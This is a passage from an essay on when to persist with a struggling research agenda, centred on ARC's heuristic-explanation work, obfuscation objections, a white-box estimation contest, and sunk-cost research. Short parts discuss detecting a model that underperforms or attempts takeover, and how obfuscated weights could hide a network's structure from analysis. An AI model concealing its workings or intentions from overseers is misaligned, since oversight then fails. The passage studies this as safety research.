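Dmitry Vaintrob, who spent about three months at ARC on a work trial, doubted that heuristic explanations could form a single theory. ARC wanted a language that combined statistical arguments with logical proof, but Vaintrob thought the two just happened to be useful in some of the same places. He gave the example of cats' coats, which have predictable randomness but don't lead anyone to conclude that there is a general theory of statistics and cats.

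He changed his mind in 2025 after Scott Aaronson explained to him how the no-coincidence principle fits in. Suppose that the last output bit of a circuit is always 0, and somebody wants to know why. There are at least two kinds of answer:

- The bit may depend on only three of the inputs. If the circuit is otherwise random, the bit has a 1 in 256 chance of being 0 for all eight combinations, so the result is only mildly surprising. For a bit that depended randomly on 100 inputs, the chance would be 1 in 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰.
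- The circuit may search for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis and output 1 only if it finds one. It always outputs 0 because the hypothesis is true, and a complete explanation has to include a proof.

Explaining every surprising circuit therefore requires both statistics and proofs, often for different parts of the same circuit. Vaintrob concluded that ARC had identified an interesting class of questions and perhaps a missing theory. He still expected any sufficiently ambitious form of the principle to fail, because some true statements have no proof and because cryptography can hide the reason for a surprise from anyone without a secret key. His retraction makes it more plausible that a theory exists, but doesn't show that such a theory would apply to large networks.

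### Hiding the structure of a network

Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) is the clearest form of the cryptographic objection. A neural network is a program, so if iO is possible, somebody could scramble a network's weights without changing what it does. In the earlier example, an estimator could read the three conditions directly from an ordinary program, but it might not find them in an obfuscated version and would then need about 10¹⁸ samples again. Winer accepts that if someone deliberately obfuscated a model, analysing the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case.

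The objection shows that explanations can be very hard to find, but not that they don't exist. The original program, together with the random choices used to scramble it, would explain the scrambled one. Anybody could check this by scrambling the original again with the same choices and comparing the results.

ARC answers with a train-and-explain version of the principle, in which the explaining algorithm receives the same random choices as the training algorithm. If training first builds a plain network and then obfuscates it, the explaining algorithm can repeat the first part and record the plain network before its structure disappears. This avoids a negative result by using information the result leaves out, as Shamir and his colleagues did when they used the formula itself.

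The answer doesn't help anyone who has only the finished weights, such as a user of a downloaded model whose developer kept no record of the training. It also requires structure to appear in steps that the explaining algorithm can follow. There is no particular reason to think that ordinary training obfuscates networks, especially since known iO schemes are far too slow to use. But ARC plans to train models against its own estimates, and if those estimates miss some kinds of danger, training may favour networks that have them.

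So far ARC can describe only roughly how it would record structure. Winer's example is AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned entirely from playing against itself. The rules of the games, the training program and a random seed are enough to reproduce it, but only by repeating the whole training run. ARC might add further descriptions, each longer but faster to run than the one before, until the estimator could use the series within its time limit. Winer calls many of these thoughts "half-baked", because ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into a better estimate. He says continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

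### Estimating random networks without sampling

ARC has made more progress on networks with random weights, which have no learned structure to explain. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are networks arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its weights, adds up the results, and passes on the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The task is to estimate one particular network's average output over random inputs drawn from a bell curve.

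A formula can give the average output of a single neuron. Suppose the neuron has two independent, normally distributed inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, and weights of 0.6 and 0.8. Their weighted sum has mean 0 and variance 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. If the neuron replaces negative sums with 0, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this average by sampling would take about 3,400 inputs to bring the typical error down to 0.01.

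The next layer is harder because its inputs no longer follow a bell curve. The researchers' method, *cumulant propagation*, passes a summary of each layer's outputs to the next layer. The summary includes each output's average and how each pair of outputs varies together. It can also include higher cumulants, which measure how far the outputs depart from a bell curve. Adding more of these makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

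Wu and his co-authors prove that, for a fixed number of layers, a wide enough network and a small enough target error, their best method needs about n times less computation than sampling, where n is the number of neurons in each layer. The proof covers neurons whose response is a polynomial, but the main experiments used the rule described above. With 256 neurons in each layer, the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 for two hidden layers (those between input and output) and 10 to 100 for four. With eight hidden layers, the versions that included fourth-order cumulants began to do worse than sampling.

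They also tested rare events by estimating how often an output neuron's total would exceed 3 in a network with four hidden layers. The method used about as much computing as 5,695 samples, and sampling with that much computing gives very little information about events rarer than 1 in 5,695. The method's typical error was under 30% for events 100 times rarer (about 1 in 570,000). It remained better than every alternative they tried for events as rare as nearly 1 in 57 million.

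These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The saving in running time is probably smaller, because the current code spends most of its time on steps that add little to the count. Still, this is a success for the agenda, because it shows that analysing weights can beat sampling on a problem where sampling had been the obvious choice.

### The public contest

In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and AIcrowd, a company that runs online competitions, invited the public to improve on these methods. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC allowed entrants to use any method, including sampling and AI assistance, but wrote that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

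| Round | Neurons per layer | Hidden layers | Layers ÷ neurons | Methods that did best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | Cumulant propagation combined with learned networks |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | Variations of sampling |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | None listed on ARC's blog in November 2026 |

ARC made the networks deeper for Phase 1, hoping to encourage more thorough mechanistic methods, but sampling won. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the organisers then made the networks wider and shallower so that methods like cumulant propagation could compete. In both phases, the computing budget was enough to run a network on about 65,000 random inputs.

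The fourth column of the table helps to explain the change. Wu and colleagues conjecture that their error is proportional to the ratio of layers to neurons, raised to the power of the highest cumulant order they track. Reducing that ratio from 1/8 to 1/64 would therefore make the error 512 times smaller for a method that tracks cumulants up to third order. The organisers were open about this, and the new networks are still a demanding test. But a win for a mechanistic method in Phase 2 would be weak evidence about how such methods perform on the deeper networks of Phase 1.

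One Phase 1 entry made large gains without explaining the networks. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes running every network on the same carefully spaced set of inputs and using a faster way to multiply matrices. The entry's error was about 2.7 times smaller than the contest's sampling reference, and its score, which also rewards using less computing, was 4.2 times better. Little is known about the leading entries. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey, cites a contestant who checked 1,405 submissions and found 864 that scored better than their own, nearly all without a public description.

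Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026. The Alignment Research Center's list of posts still showed no results in November.

The Phase 1 result doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, since there may be a better mechanistic method that nobody has found. But the principle is supposed to apply to every type of network, and ARC doesn't know how to match sampling on very deep networks even when their weights are random.

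### From random to trained networks

Trained networks are much further from being fully explained. In January 2026 ARC released AlgZoo, a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, as a test of attempts to explain networks completely. The largest network that ARC thought it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters and picked out the second-largest of three numbers. A network with a trillion parameters is about 30 billion times larger than that one.

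Earlier experiments on small trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, were also discouraging. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on that research, reports that methods using the weights were better than plain sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs, but worse than the best methods that only ran the model. ARC then turned to simpler random networks.

ARC starts with random networks because a trained network probably still contains the messy behaviour of a random one, with learned structure added. Interpretability researchers often explain part of a network's behaviour and then find that the rest depends on many small effects they can't follow. ARC thinks a good method for random networks would deal with those effects, so that researchers could concentrate on what each step of training adds.

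This is a sensible order of work, but the results on random networks test only the estimator, not whether anyone can find an explanation, which is what Matolcsi's objections and iO are about. Wu and colleagues did use their estimates instead of samples to train a student network with 8 neurons in each layer to imitate a random teacher with 16. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because their guarantees don't cover partly trained networks.

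### Christiano's return

Paul Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), he describes its work as the most promising single backup plan in case more conventional alignment methods stop working. He gives the work about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time, and thinks that if it fails, ARC may well know within 6–12 months.

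He separates the agenda into two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely. Physicists and mathematicians are often surprised by an experiment, but he thinks they have almost always come to understand the result. He sees trained networks as more complex than the systems they study, but not different in kind.

The second bet is that explaining something a network does is not much harder than it was for gradient descent to find it. Christiano gives this less than even odds. His argument for it is that mathematicians have both found and reliably explained thousands of phenomena by hand, so gradient descent might be able to explain what it finds. But mathematicians tend to choose problems they have some hope of understanding, which weakens the comparison. A few of their explanations also took centuries, while ARC's would have to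 be ready when training ends.

In the comments, Christiano described what success would look like for a chess program. The estimator would give a lower probability of winning a particular game when the program wasn't trying to win, though it would never report that the program wasn't trying. For a more dangerous model, developers could estimate the probability that an investigation would find something horribly wrong, and that probability should rise sharply when the model began an attempt to take over.

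That would not catch a model whose actions would look harmless even to investigators. Christiano thinks ARC will then have to define the diamond as whatever causes the camera and other instruments to show a diamond, and says his account of how to do this is far from complete.

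## Signals that separate fruitful persistence from sunk cost

Unlike Christiano, most groups with an unanswered counterexample can't say when they expect to know whether their plan has failed. They have to judge from the work so far whether they still have a good reason to continue or are continuing because of the effort they have already put in, which is a sunk cost.

A sign that a struggling agenda is healthy helps people decide whether to continue it only if they can see the sign before the outcome is known, and if it appears less often in agendas that fail. Defenders of a struggling agenda usually point to some such sign, but these are easy to find once an agenda has succeeded.

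### Six signals, read before the outcome

The successes in cryptography, complexity theory and physics suggest six signals, which an observer could have looked for by asking these questions:

- Does the objection leave some useful version of the goal untouched?
- Are the unproved assumptions getting closer to ones that people already rely on for other purposes?
- When somebody breaks a proposal, do the researchers gain a new concept, or do they only add a patch?
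- Can they now state the obstacle as a sharper problem, whose solution anybody could recognise?
- Do partial results have uses that don't depend on the agenda succeeding?
- Can people outside the group check whether it is making progress?

Nine programmes can be tested this way, each as it stood at a date (in parentheses) when nobody knew how it would end. Four later reached some version of their goal: program obfuscation (2018), interactive proofs (1988), computing on encrypted data (2008) and quantum computing (early 1995, just before Shor's error-correcting code). The other five did not reach theirs by their own methods: knapsack encryption (mid-1982, after Shamir's first attack), SIDH (2021), quantum bit commitment (1994), geometric complexity theory (2013) and MIRI's agenda (2018).

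| Signal | Successes that showed it | Failures that also showed it |
|---|---|---|
| The objection covers less than the goal | All four | Knapsacks, SIDH, bit commitment, geometric complexity theory |
| Assumptions become more standard | Obfuscation | None |
| Breaks yield new concepts | Obfuscation, interactive proofs | MIRI, on its own account; SIDH, but only from the break that ended it |
| The obstacle becomes a sharper problem | Obfuscation, interactive proofs | Geometric complexity theory |
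| Partial results have other uses | Obfuscation, interactive proofs, encrypted computation | SIDH, geometric complexity theory |
| Outsiders can check progress | All four | All except MIRI |

In almost every failure, the objection left room to continue. Shamir's attack did not apply to several knapsack variants, and the known attack on relatives of SIDH didn't work on SIDH itself. Without that room, a group has nothing left to try, but having it is very weak evidence that the group will succeed.

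A more precisely stated problem is less reassuring than it looks. By 2013, researchers in geometric complexity theory had proved that a single occurrence obstruction would be enough. Researchers on obfuscation had the same kind of proof about the simpler ingredients they were looking for, and both groups kept failing to find what they needed. The ingredient for obfuscation turned out to exist. The occurrence obstruction didn't, and because the problem was stated so precisely, three researchers were able to prove this and end geometric complexity theory's main approach.

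Outside checking works in a similar way. It let strangers break SIDH within weeks of its selection for further study, whereas MIRI's supporters had to wait for its leaders to announce that the work had largely failed. Both signals mostly affect how soon a group will learn that it is wrong. They don't make the group more likely to be right, but learning of failure sooner helps a lot when deciding whether to continue for another year.

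New concepts can also benefit somebody else's agenda. The mathematics that destroyed SIDH improved a rival signature scheme.

Of the six signals, only the move towards standard assumptions appears in a success and in no failures, and it appears only once. Its absence is no reason to stop, since Gentry's first encryption scheme needed a new assumption. The last-minute successes are hard to identify with any checklist. Quantum computing showed two of the six signals in early 1995, while geometric complexity theory showed four in 2013, so an observer who counted signals would have backed the wrong one.

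Nine famous cases can't establish how often anything happens. Some entries in the table are debatable, and it is hard to fill them in without being influenced by the outcomes. But the right-hand column shows that most of these signals are compatible with failure.

### Progressive and degenerating programmes

Lakatos, who had analysed replies to counterexamples in mathematics, later tried to explain more generally when scientists should persist with a theory that has failed a test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he held that scientists work within a research programme, a series of theories that share a *hard core* of central claims. A *protective belt* of auxiliary assumptions surrounds this core. When a prediction fails, scientists keep the core and change the belt. If a planet strays from its predicted orbit, for instance, a Newtonian keeps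 the law of gravitation and looks for an unseen body pulling on the planet.

Continuing despite an unanswered counterexample can be reasonable for a very long time. Copernicus's system implied that nearer stars should appear to shift slightly against farther ones as the Earth moves. Nobody detected a shift for nearly three centuries, until better telescopes revealed it in 1838.

Lakatos distinguished fruitful persistence from stubbornness by looking at what changes to a programme achieve. A programme is *progressive* if its new versions predict surprising facts that rival programmes don't, and some of those predictions come true. Halley used Newton's theory to predict when and where a comet would return, and it did. A programme is *degenerating* if it predicts nothing new, or if its new predictions keep failing and its supporters explain each failure afterwards.

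Alignment agendas seldom make predictions of this kind, but ARC has come close. ARC expected that mechanistic methods could beat sampling. They did for wide, shallow random networks, but not in the contest round with deeper ones. If ARC kept replying after each round that nobody had found the best method yet, Lakatos would have called the programme degenerating.

Lakatos's criticism of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap fits theoretical work better. Carnap set out to show how facts can partly confirm scientific theories. This raised sub-problems, which raised further sub-problems, and he kept solving some of them, so the programme looked active. It ended in technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Shifting to a more important problem is fine, but Lakatos called this a *degenerating problem-shift*, in which researchers solve problems less interesting than the original one. In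 extreme cases they work only on problems they have created themselves.

Taken literally, the test would have counted against obfuscation research just before it succeeded. The researchers needed the last missing piece, a special pseudorandom generator, only because of their own earlier constructions. But they had a proof that it would let them build indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), while Carnap had no comparable proof that solving problems about urns would achieve his original goal. So a self-made problem should worry a group mainly when nobody can explain how solving it would bring the original goal closer.

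By this standard, both alignment agendas fall between fruitful persistence and sunk cost. Debate's theorems achieve the goal only for questions with stable arguments, and ARC has no theorem that extends its work from random networks to trained ones.

### Why not wait a little longer?

Paul Feyerabend, a friend and critic of Lakatos, agreed with him that scientists should often keep a theory that the facts seem to refute, because the supporting sciences may lag behind it. For example, Copernicus's theory and the telescope arrived well before an adequate account of how the eye sees through lenses.

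Lakatos judged research programmes only in the long run. Feyerabend objected in *Consolations for the Specialist* that this standard has practical force only with a time limit, since otherwise nobody knows when to apply it. But any limit could cut off a good programme, because what looks like degeneration may be the start of a long advance. "If you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" he asked. A time limit therefore opens the standard to much the same criticism that Lakatos had made of instant rejection.

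A later case counted against Lakatos's side. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's help, argued that the programme that explained group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating compared with its hereditarian rival. In 1987 James Flynn reported large rises in scores from one generation to the next, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme moved ahead.

Lakatos replied to objections of this kind by separating appraisal from advice. He held that philosophers can judge how well a programme is doing, and that its supporters must admit its record but may still continue. Feyerabend answered that a standard that never requires anyone to stop is hardly different from "anything goes". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy found no developed reply in Lakatos's surviving letters and considers the problem open.

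Alignment researchers can sometimes set a deadline for an agenda based on events outside the theory, as MIRI's leaders did with the expected arrival of very powerful AI. Copernicus's followers had no such deadline. A deadline doesn't fully settle whether to continue, because people disagree about when it falls, and an agenda that looks too slow may speed up.

Feyerabend proposed combining tenacity with *proliferation*, the constant invention of alternatives. He thought that awkward facts alone should not remove a theory, but that a rival could, by making the theory's difficulties more vivid and promising a way to solve them. For a field, the question then becomes how many people should work on an agenda rather than whether anyone should. A few people can continue it while most work on something else, and the most useful evidence against it may be a rival that can handle its counterexample.

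### Accepting a method and pursuing it

Larry Laudan, another philosopher of science, distinguished between *accepting* a theory and *pursuing* it, both of which can be called "support". Accepting a theory means treating it as true, or at least as something people may rely on, and requires evidence. Pursuing a theory means spending effort developing it, which a scientist can reasonably do without believing it. Analogies and rules of thumb are poor grounds for acceptance but often good enough for choosing what to work on. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) builds on this distinction.

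The difference between accepting a method and pursuing it explains how Christiano could spend years on iterated amplification while rejecting it by his own rule. A sound counterexample is enough to reject the current method, and in particular to rule out deploying it on the basis of a worst-case guarantee, but it is only one consideration in deciding whether to work on a better version. The intuitions behind his estimated odds of success are a reasonable basis for continuing the research, though they would be a terrible reason to accept the method. People make a mistake when they pursue an agenda under the looser standard and then, after some years, talk as if it had met the stricter one.

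Laudan also proposed that pursuing a research tradition is rational if it progresses faster than any rival, as von Eckardt (1990) summarises the rule in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*. Progress here means how effectively the tradition's theories solve problems over time. Von Eckardt criticises the rule, and the history of cryptography gives further reasons to doubt it. Between 2001 and 2013, obfuscation would have ranked below almost anything else a cryptographer might have worked on by this measure. Knapsack designers, meanwhile, kept producing new schemes that solved the previous scheme's problem.

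Duerr and Fischer prefer to weigh the knowledge a project might produce against its cost. One attractive kind of project will teach something important whichever way it turns out. From the 1980s until 2012, physicists expected collisions at the Large Hadron Collider to be highly informative whether they revealed the Higgs boson or ruled it out. Christiano's search for either an algorithm or an account of why none exists is close to this ideal, and MIRI's private agenda was much further from it.

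Whether to continue an agenda also depends on who is deciding. In *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer treat the rationality of a pursuit as relative to who is pursuing it, what they are pursuing, and the goals involved. A graduate student who wants to learn proof techniques and a company that needs a safety method by next year can therefore reasonably disagree about whether to pursue debate.

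### Experiments on sunk cost

All of this assumes that researchers judge their prospects honestly. Psychologists have tested whether past spending distorts such judgments.

The best-known field experiment is by Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*. They randomly assigned the first 60 people who came to buy a season ticket at Ohio University's theatre to pay $15 (the normal price), $13 or $8. They excluded six people who were buying as couples and counted the tickets that the other 54 used. Once people have their tickets, the price they paid should not affect whether a play is worth seeing.

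| Price paid | People | Tickets used, first five plays | Tickets used, last five plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 18 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $13 | 19 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $8 | 17 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

People who had paid full price used more tickets in the first half of the season, but there was no significant difference in the second half. This evidence is weaker than its fame suggests, because the groups were small and the first-half differences were significant only in a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. Price had no significant effect over the whole season.

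The questionnaires gave much larger effects. In one, students imagined running an airline company that had spent $10 million on a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90% complete, a competitor began selling a better one. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last 10% of the budget. Other students read that an employee had suggested spending $1 million to develop such a plane from scratch, with the competitor's plane already on the market. Only 10 of 60 agreed.

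Arkes and Blumer then asked new groups to rate the plane's chance of financial success from 0 to 100. The average was 41 among those with money already in the project and 34 among those without. This may be the most important result for research, because a group that asks its own members for the odds could get an inflated answer even if everyone is sincere. The experiment doesn't show whether optimism led people to continue or the decision to continue made them optimistic.

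Barry Staw's 1976 experiment tested how personal responsibility for a choice affects later investment in it. He had 240 business students play a finance officer at a company with two divisions. Half the students chose which division would get $10 million, and half learned that someone else had chosen. They all then saw five years of results and divided another $20 million between the divisions. Students whose own choice had done badly gave that division about $13 million on average. In the other three conditions, the previously chosen division got an average of between about $8 million and $9.5 million.

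That finding has not held up well. Michał Białek and two colleagues repeated the study with 365 people and found no effect of responsibility (Economics and Business Review, 2021). Participants gave more to whichever division was doing better. The replication did not ask participants to justify their first choice in writing, as Staw's students had to, and that difference might matter. FORRT's replication database lists this failure and one mixed result in its entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy*. A preregistered study, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), reports partial support.

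Evidence for a general sunk-cost effect is better but still uneven. Researchers mostly invest time, but in an earlier experiment by Dilip Soman, people choosing between projects were influenced by money they had already spent and not by time. Petrov, Chan and colleagues repeated the experiment with 821 people in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money* (2023) and found the effect for both. In another task, about theatre and concert tickets, time still had less influence than money. These choices were hypothetical, though, and the article in Economics and Business Review cites a 2020 experiment in which the same people showed the sunk-cost effect in hypothetical scenarios but the reverse effect when they had to act.

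Why people honor sunk costs is also only partly clear. Arkes and Blumer thought people want to avoid looking wasteful, and *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* replicated two of three studies on that motive. Other people may also reward persistence. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021), in *Staying the Course*, ran three experiments with 3,888 participants and concluded that decision makers who stick to a failing course are both trusted and trustworthy. If funders and colleagues react the same way, a researcher who stops may lose their trust as well as the project.

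None of these experiments involved alignment researchers, or scientists choosing what to work on. Still, the radar question suggests a useful check. A group can ask someone who has never worked on its agenda whether they would spend the next year on it if they inherited all its results and tools. The inheritance matters because knowledge that makes the next step easier is still valuable, and only the effort that went into acquiring it is sunk.

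### Two defences of persistence

Some philosophers think the usual advice to ignore sunk costs is too simple. Thomas Kelly argues in *Sunk Costs, Rationality, and Acting for the Sake of the Past* (2004) that people can reasonably care whether earlier sacrifices were in vain, and that what they do next can affect whether they were. For example, someone may finish a dead friend's book so that the friend's work won't have been in vain, without committing the sunk cost fallacy.

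A researcher could likewise want five years of work to have led somewhere. By Kelly's argument, that wish could be a reason to continue, but the wish doesn't make the missing step any more likely to exist. It also seems a small reason when the work is meant to protect other people, who have no stake in whether those five years turn out to be worthwhile.

Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul argue in *Grit* (2019) that someone committed to a difficult goal may reasonably require more evidence than a detached observer would before losing confidence, within the range that the evidence allows. Failures and rejections are real evidence that a difficult project won't succeed, but a person who lowered their confidence after each one would abandon almost every difficult project, including ones that would have worked.

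It is plausible that researchers need more confidence in their agenda than a detached observer would have. Cryptographers who needed to believe in obfuscation to work on it helped the field. The case is much less plausible for the people who fund the research, or for a laboratory deciding whether its safety plan can depend on the result. They don't need the same resilience to do their jobs, so they should use the detached observer's estimate.

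### The failures that nobody remembers

Even a detached observer will be too optimistic if most of the cases they know are successes. Historians of science celebrate ideas that worked after everyone had dismissed them. Programmes that people quietly dropped leave few papers and even fewer anecdotes, as a commenter on Shimi's essay complained.

Suppose 100 agendas have an unanswered counterexample and five of them eventually succeed. If books describe all five successes but only one failure in ten, a reader will read about roughly 15 agendas, a third of which succeeded, even though the true success rate is 5%.

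The same problem affects signals. Suppose 5 of 100 agendas succeed, and an encouraging signal appears in 80% of the successes and 60% of the failures. Then four successes and 57 failures show it, and seeing it raises an agenda's chance of success from 5% to only about 7%. If just 10% of failures showed it, the chance would rise to about 30%. A reader can estimate the share of successes that show a signal from books about successes, but estimating the share of failures requires evidence from failures, including the forgotten ones. Five well-documented failures are enough to show that this share isn't zero for most signals, but too few to estimate it well.

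Mathematics offers a less selective record, because people publish conjectures before they know whether they will be proved. Ryohei Hisano and Didier Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, could not reject a simple model in which each open conjecture has about a 1% chance of being proved in any year. The model implies an average wait of 100 years and a roughly 10% chance of proof in the next decade. It also implies that a conjecture that has been open for 80 years is as likely to be proved next year as a new one.

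Hisano and Sornette doubted that their data could support firm conclusions. The list of conjectures was incomplete, and the number of mathematicians had grown enormously over the period. A rate from an era when people found every proof may also be a poor guide now that AI has settled Valiant's conjecture. More importantly for research agendas, the model covers proofs by anybody, using any method. Valiant's conjecture would count as a success after 47 years, even though geometric complexity theory didn't supply the proof.

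Experts' forecasts have the same limitation. William Gasarch, a computer scientist, polled his colleagues about P versus NP in 2002, 2012 and 2019. The share who thought that P and NP differ rose from 61% to 83% and then 88%, while the share who expected an answer before 2100 stayed between about half and two-thirds. So the respondents became more confident in the answer, but not much more confident that anyone would soon prove it. They were also volunteers, and agreement among people who read the same papers is not independent evidence.

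Forecasts about particular programmes are more relevant, and their record is mixed. Bishop was right about obfuscation, while Soares was wrong about MIRI's research, Costello about SIKE, and Fortnow and Sipser about interactive proofs. All of them were leading experts in their subjects. People remember these forecasts because of what happened next, so this list can't show how often experts are right.

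## Deciding whether to continue, with numbers

A group that decides to spend another year on an agenda is relying on a forecast, even if nobody writes it down. Writing it down as a calculation shows which guesses the decision depends on. Experts' forecasts have a mixed record, and the calculation doesn't make this one accurate.

### What an objection does to the odds

Suppose 100 agendas look equally promising and 20 of them will eventually succeed. If 60% of the successes and 90% of the failures meet an objection that nobody can answer at the time, that makes 12 successes and 72 failures. An agenda with such an objection therefore has a 12 in 84 chance of success, or about 14%. A fall from 20% to 14% will seldom be enough to change a decision.

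The agenda's estimated chance of success depends heavily on how often successful agendas meet objections of this kind. If 90% of them do, the objection doesn't change the estimate. If only 20% do, the estimate falls to about 5%. Obfuscation, interactive proofs, encrypted computation and quantum computing all met such an objection, which suggests that the rate is high, but those cases are famous partly because somebody overcame the objection.

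If a proof shows that the goal itself is impossible, the agenda's chance of success is zero. But people may be unsure whether the proof covers every useful version of the goal. If there is a 10% chance that it doesn't cover some version, and that version has the original 20% chance of success, the agenda's chance is about 2%. Bit commitment had such a version, which relied on the speed of light.

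Three separate objections, each as strong as the one above, would lower the chance from 20% to about 7%. That calculation is wrong if the objections are different forms of the same difficulty. For example, the human simulator was a counterexample to many ELK proposals, but researchers learned less about the goal from each failure after the first few.

### Years without a solution

Time without success is also evidence. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the missing step exists, and that if it does, the group finds it at a rate of 0.3 a year, which means about a 26% chance in any one year. After t years without success, the chance that the step exists is

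0.3e^(−0.3t) ÷ (0.3e^(−0.3t) + 0.7).

After five years this is about 9%. Two more years then offer about a 4% chance of finding the step, compared with 14% for the first two years. Other inputs give different results:

| Initial chance that the step exists | Yearly rate if it exists | Chance that it exists after five empty years | Chance of finding it in the next two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | 9% | 4% |
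| 30% | 0.1 | 21% | 4% |
| 30% | 0.05 | 25% | 2% |
| 30% | 1 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 0.3 | 25% | 11% |
| 10% | 0.3 | 2% | 1% |

The first two rows give nearly the same chance of finding the step in the next two years, even though they give different chances that it exists. If the problem is harder, the years without a solution are weaker evidence that none exists, but a solution is also less likely in the next two years. The initial chance affects the result much more, and people usually have the least evidence for it.

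The third row resembles MIRI's position in 2020, with some hope left in the theory but little chance of an answer in time.

The weakest assumption is that the rate stays constant. Someone applying the first row to obfuscation from 2001 would have given it a 0.3% chance by 2018, two years before researchers succeeded. By 2018 researchers had found a candidate construction, many uses and a series of simpler ingredients, so the rate was probably much higher than in 2002. A group that expects partial results to raise its rate should also lower its estimate of the rate if it gets none. It should count work as well as years, since two people searching for five years have done less than twenty people searching for one.

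A group also should not apply both calculations in full if the objection is why the years produced no results, because it would be counting much of the same evidence twice.

### The value of another year

Whether a 4% chance of success justifies two years of work, or even a week, depends on what success would achieve and what the same people would otherwise do. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano puts the chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI is broadly superhuman at 20–30%. He gives ARC a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals. Based on that and some smaller benefits, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

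That is a reduction of 0.4 percentage points. If the same researchers could achieve a reduction of 0.1 points on another project, and the benefit of ARC's work is proportional to its chance of success, ARC is the better choice as long as that chance is above 2.5%. Matolcsi reported in 2025 that people at ARC usually gave its ambitious plans a 10–20% chance. He agreed that such odds would clearly justify the work, but his own estimate was much lower. With these invented figures for the alternative, the disagreement affects the decision only if his estimate is below 2.5%.

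Matolcsi also saw a decent chance that the research would produce a useful empirical technique even if the main plan failed. Most research has by-products like this, so they strengthen the case for continuing only if they are worth more than those of the alternative project.

The strongest alternative, which Christiano describes himself, is for technical people to help apply existing methods well. He thinks it fairly likely that these methods could in principle work for broadly superhuman AI but that developers will apply them too badly to prevent a takeover. He calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC's. He replies that if the methods do break down, people will probably have months or years to find new ones rather than decades, and immediate threats will take up most of their attention, so someone has to do the slow thinking beforehand.

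Learning early that a plan has failed is also valuable. Christiano gives no number for the chance that ARC would recognise failure within his 6–12 months. Suppose a group plans five years of work with a 10% chance of success, and would recognise 60% of failures after one year. It would then have a 54% chance of stopping after one year. The expected length of the project falls from five years to about 2.8, while the chance of success stays at 10%. If the first year ends with no sign of failure, the chance of success rises to about 22%.

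An early test can also stop agendas that would have succeeded. If this one stopped 30% of them, the overall chance of success would fall from 10% to 7%. The group would still get a higher chance of success per year of work than without the test. But a group can rely on saving this time only if it decides in advance what would count as failure. ARC has at least one such rule. Christiano wrote that ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as the training process itself.

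### Objections to the estimates

Multiplying guesses turns small disagreements about each one into a large disagreement about the result. Christiano's ambitious goals require ARC to find explanations automatically and efficiently, to make this work for models trained on real-world data, and to answer questions that it couldn't answer by sampling. Someone who gives each of these a 50% chance, assuming that the earlier ones succeed, gets a 12.5% chance of achieving all three. Someone who gives each 30% gets 2.7%, and neither person could easily prove the other wrong.

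People may also disagree about what a number refers to. One commenter couldn't see how existing methods might have a 70–80% chance of working for superhuman AI when Christiano had just written that they fail to align today's models with human intent. Christiano explained that he meant methods "break down" when developers can no longer use them to get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. The commenter accepted the clarification but still doubted that any current technique could scale.

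Another commenter thought the calculation leaves out a factor. In this view, an AI's alignment depends on what people want, the context and the effects on others, so even a complete explanation of the network's computation might not reveal whether the AI is aligned. If so, ARC could reach its mathematical goals and get much less safety than Christiano expects. His estimate that success would greatly reduce risk needs a defence separate from the one for the 10%.

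If the possible loss is human control of the future, almost any agenda with a non-zero chance of working appears to justify a few salaries, so the calculation is useful only for comparing agendas. Outsiders asked for the estimate may also not understand the plan. Even Matolcsi, after more than a year at ARC, said he had never fully understood Christiano's thinking.

### Why a field should keep unpopular agendas

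The calculation so far has been about one group, but a field can do better by dividing its researchers among agendas, even when everyone agrees which agenda is best. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, gives the example of continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown rigorously that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory anyway. Kitcher thinks this was better for geology than if everyone had dropped it, even if du Toit's own choice was unreasonable. He says the same of Joseph Priestley, who defended the mistaken phlogiston theory of burning long after most chemists had rejected it.

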